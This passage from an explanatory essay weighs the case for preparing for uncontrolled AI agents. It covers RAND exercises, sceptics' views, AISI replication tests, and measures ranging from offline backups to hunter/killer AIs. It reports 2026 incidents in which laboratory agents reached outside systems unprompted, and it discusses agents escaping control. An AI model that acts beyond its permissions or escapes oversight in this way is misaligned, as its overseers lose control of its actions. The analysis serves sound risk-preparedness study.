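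The RAND studies and Gruetzemacher's framework are also not fully independent. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among separate research groups would be.

### The case for preparing anyway

Sceptics think this effort prepares for a remote possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss in *AI as Normal Technology*. AISI's tests give them some support, since models' ability to replicate has grown much faster than any evidence that they are inclined to use it. The 2026 incidents are limited evidence against their view, because the laboratories' agents reached outside systems unprompted but could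 not run without the laboratories.

The usual reply is that preparation has other uses. A hospital that can work without the internet is better protected against criminals, storms and software faults as well as uncontrolled agents. The "no-regret" measures were useful in the exercise for the same reason. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience part of the case for a competitive national AI strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience because people disagree so much about the risks.

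This reply justifies some preparations better than others. Offline backups, secure communications and spare power are worth having even if no agent ever escapes. Identity checks for large computing customers may be worthwhile too, because they would hinder human criminals. But a hunter/killer AI has few other legitimate uses and could cause the kind of incident it was built to stop. A plan to set off nuclear explosions in space would be even harder to justify as a general precaution.

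The useful preparations are also the easiest to test. A water company can disconnect its control system from the internet for a day and see whether its staff can run the pumps by hand. If they can't, the company has found a problem that would also matter in an ordinary cyberattack next month.
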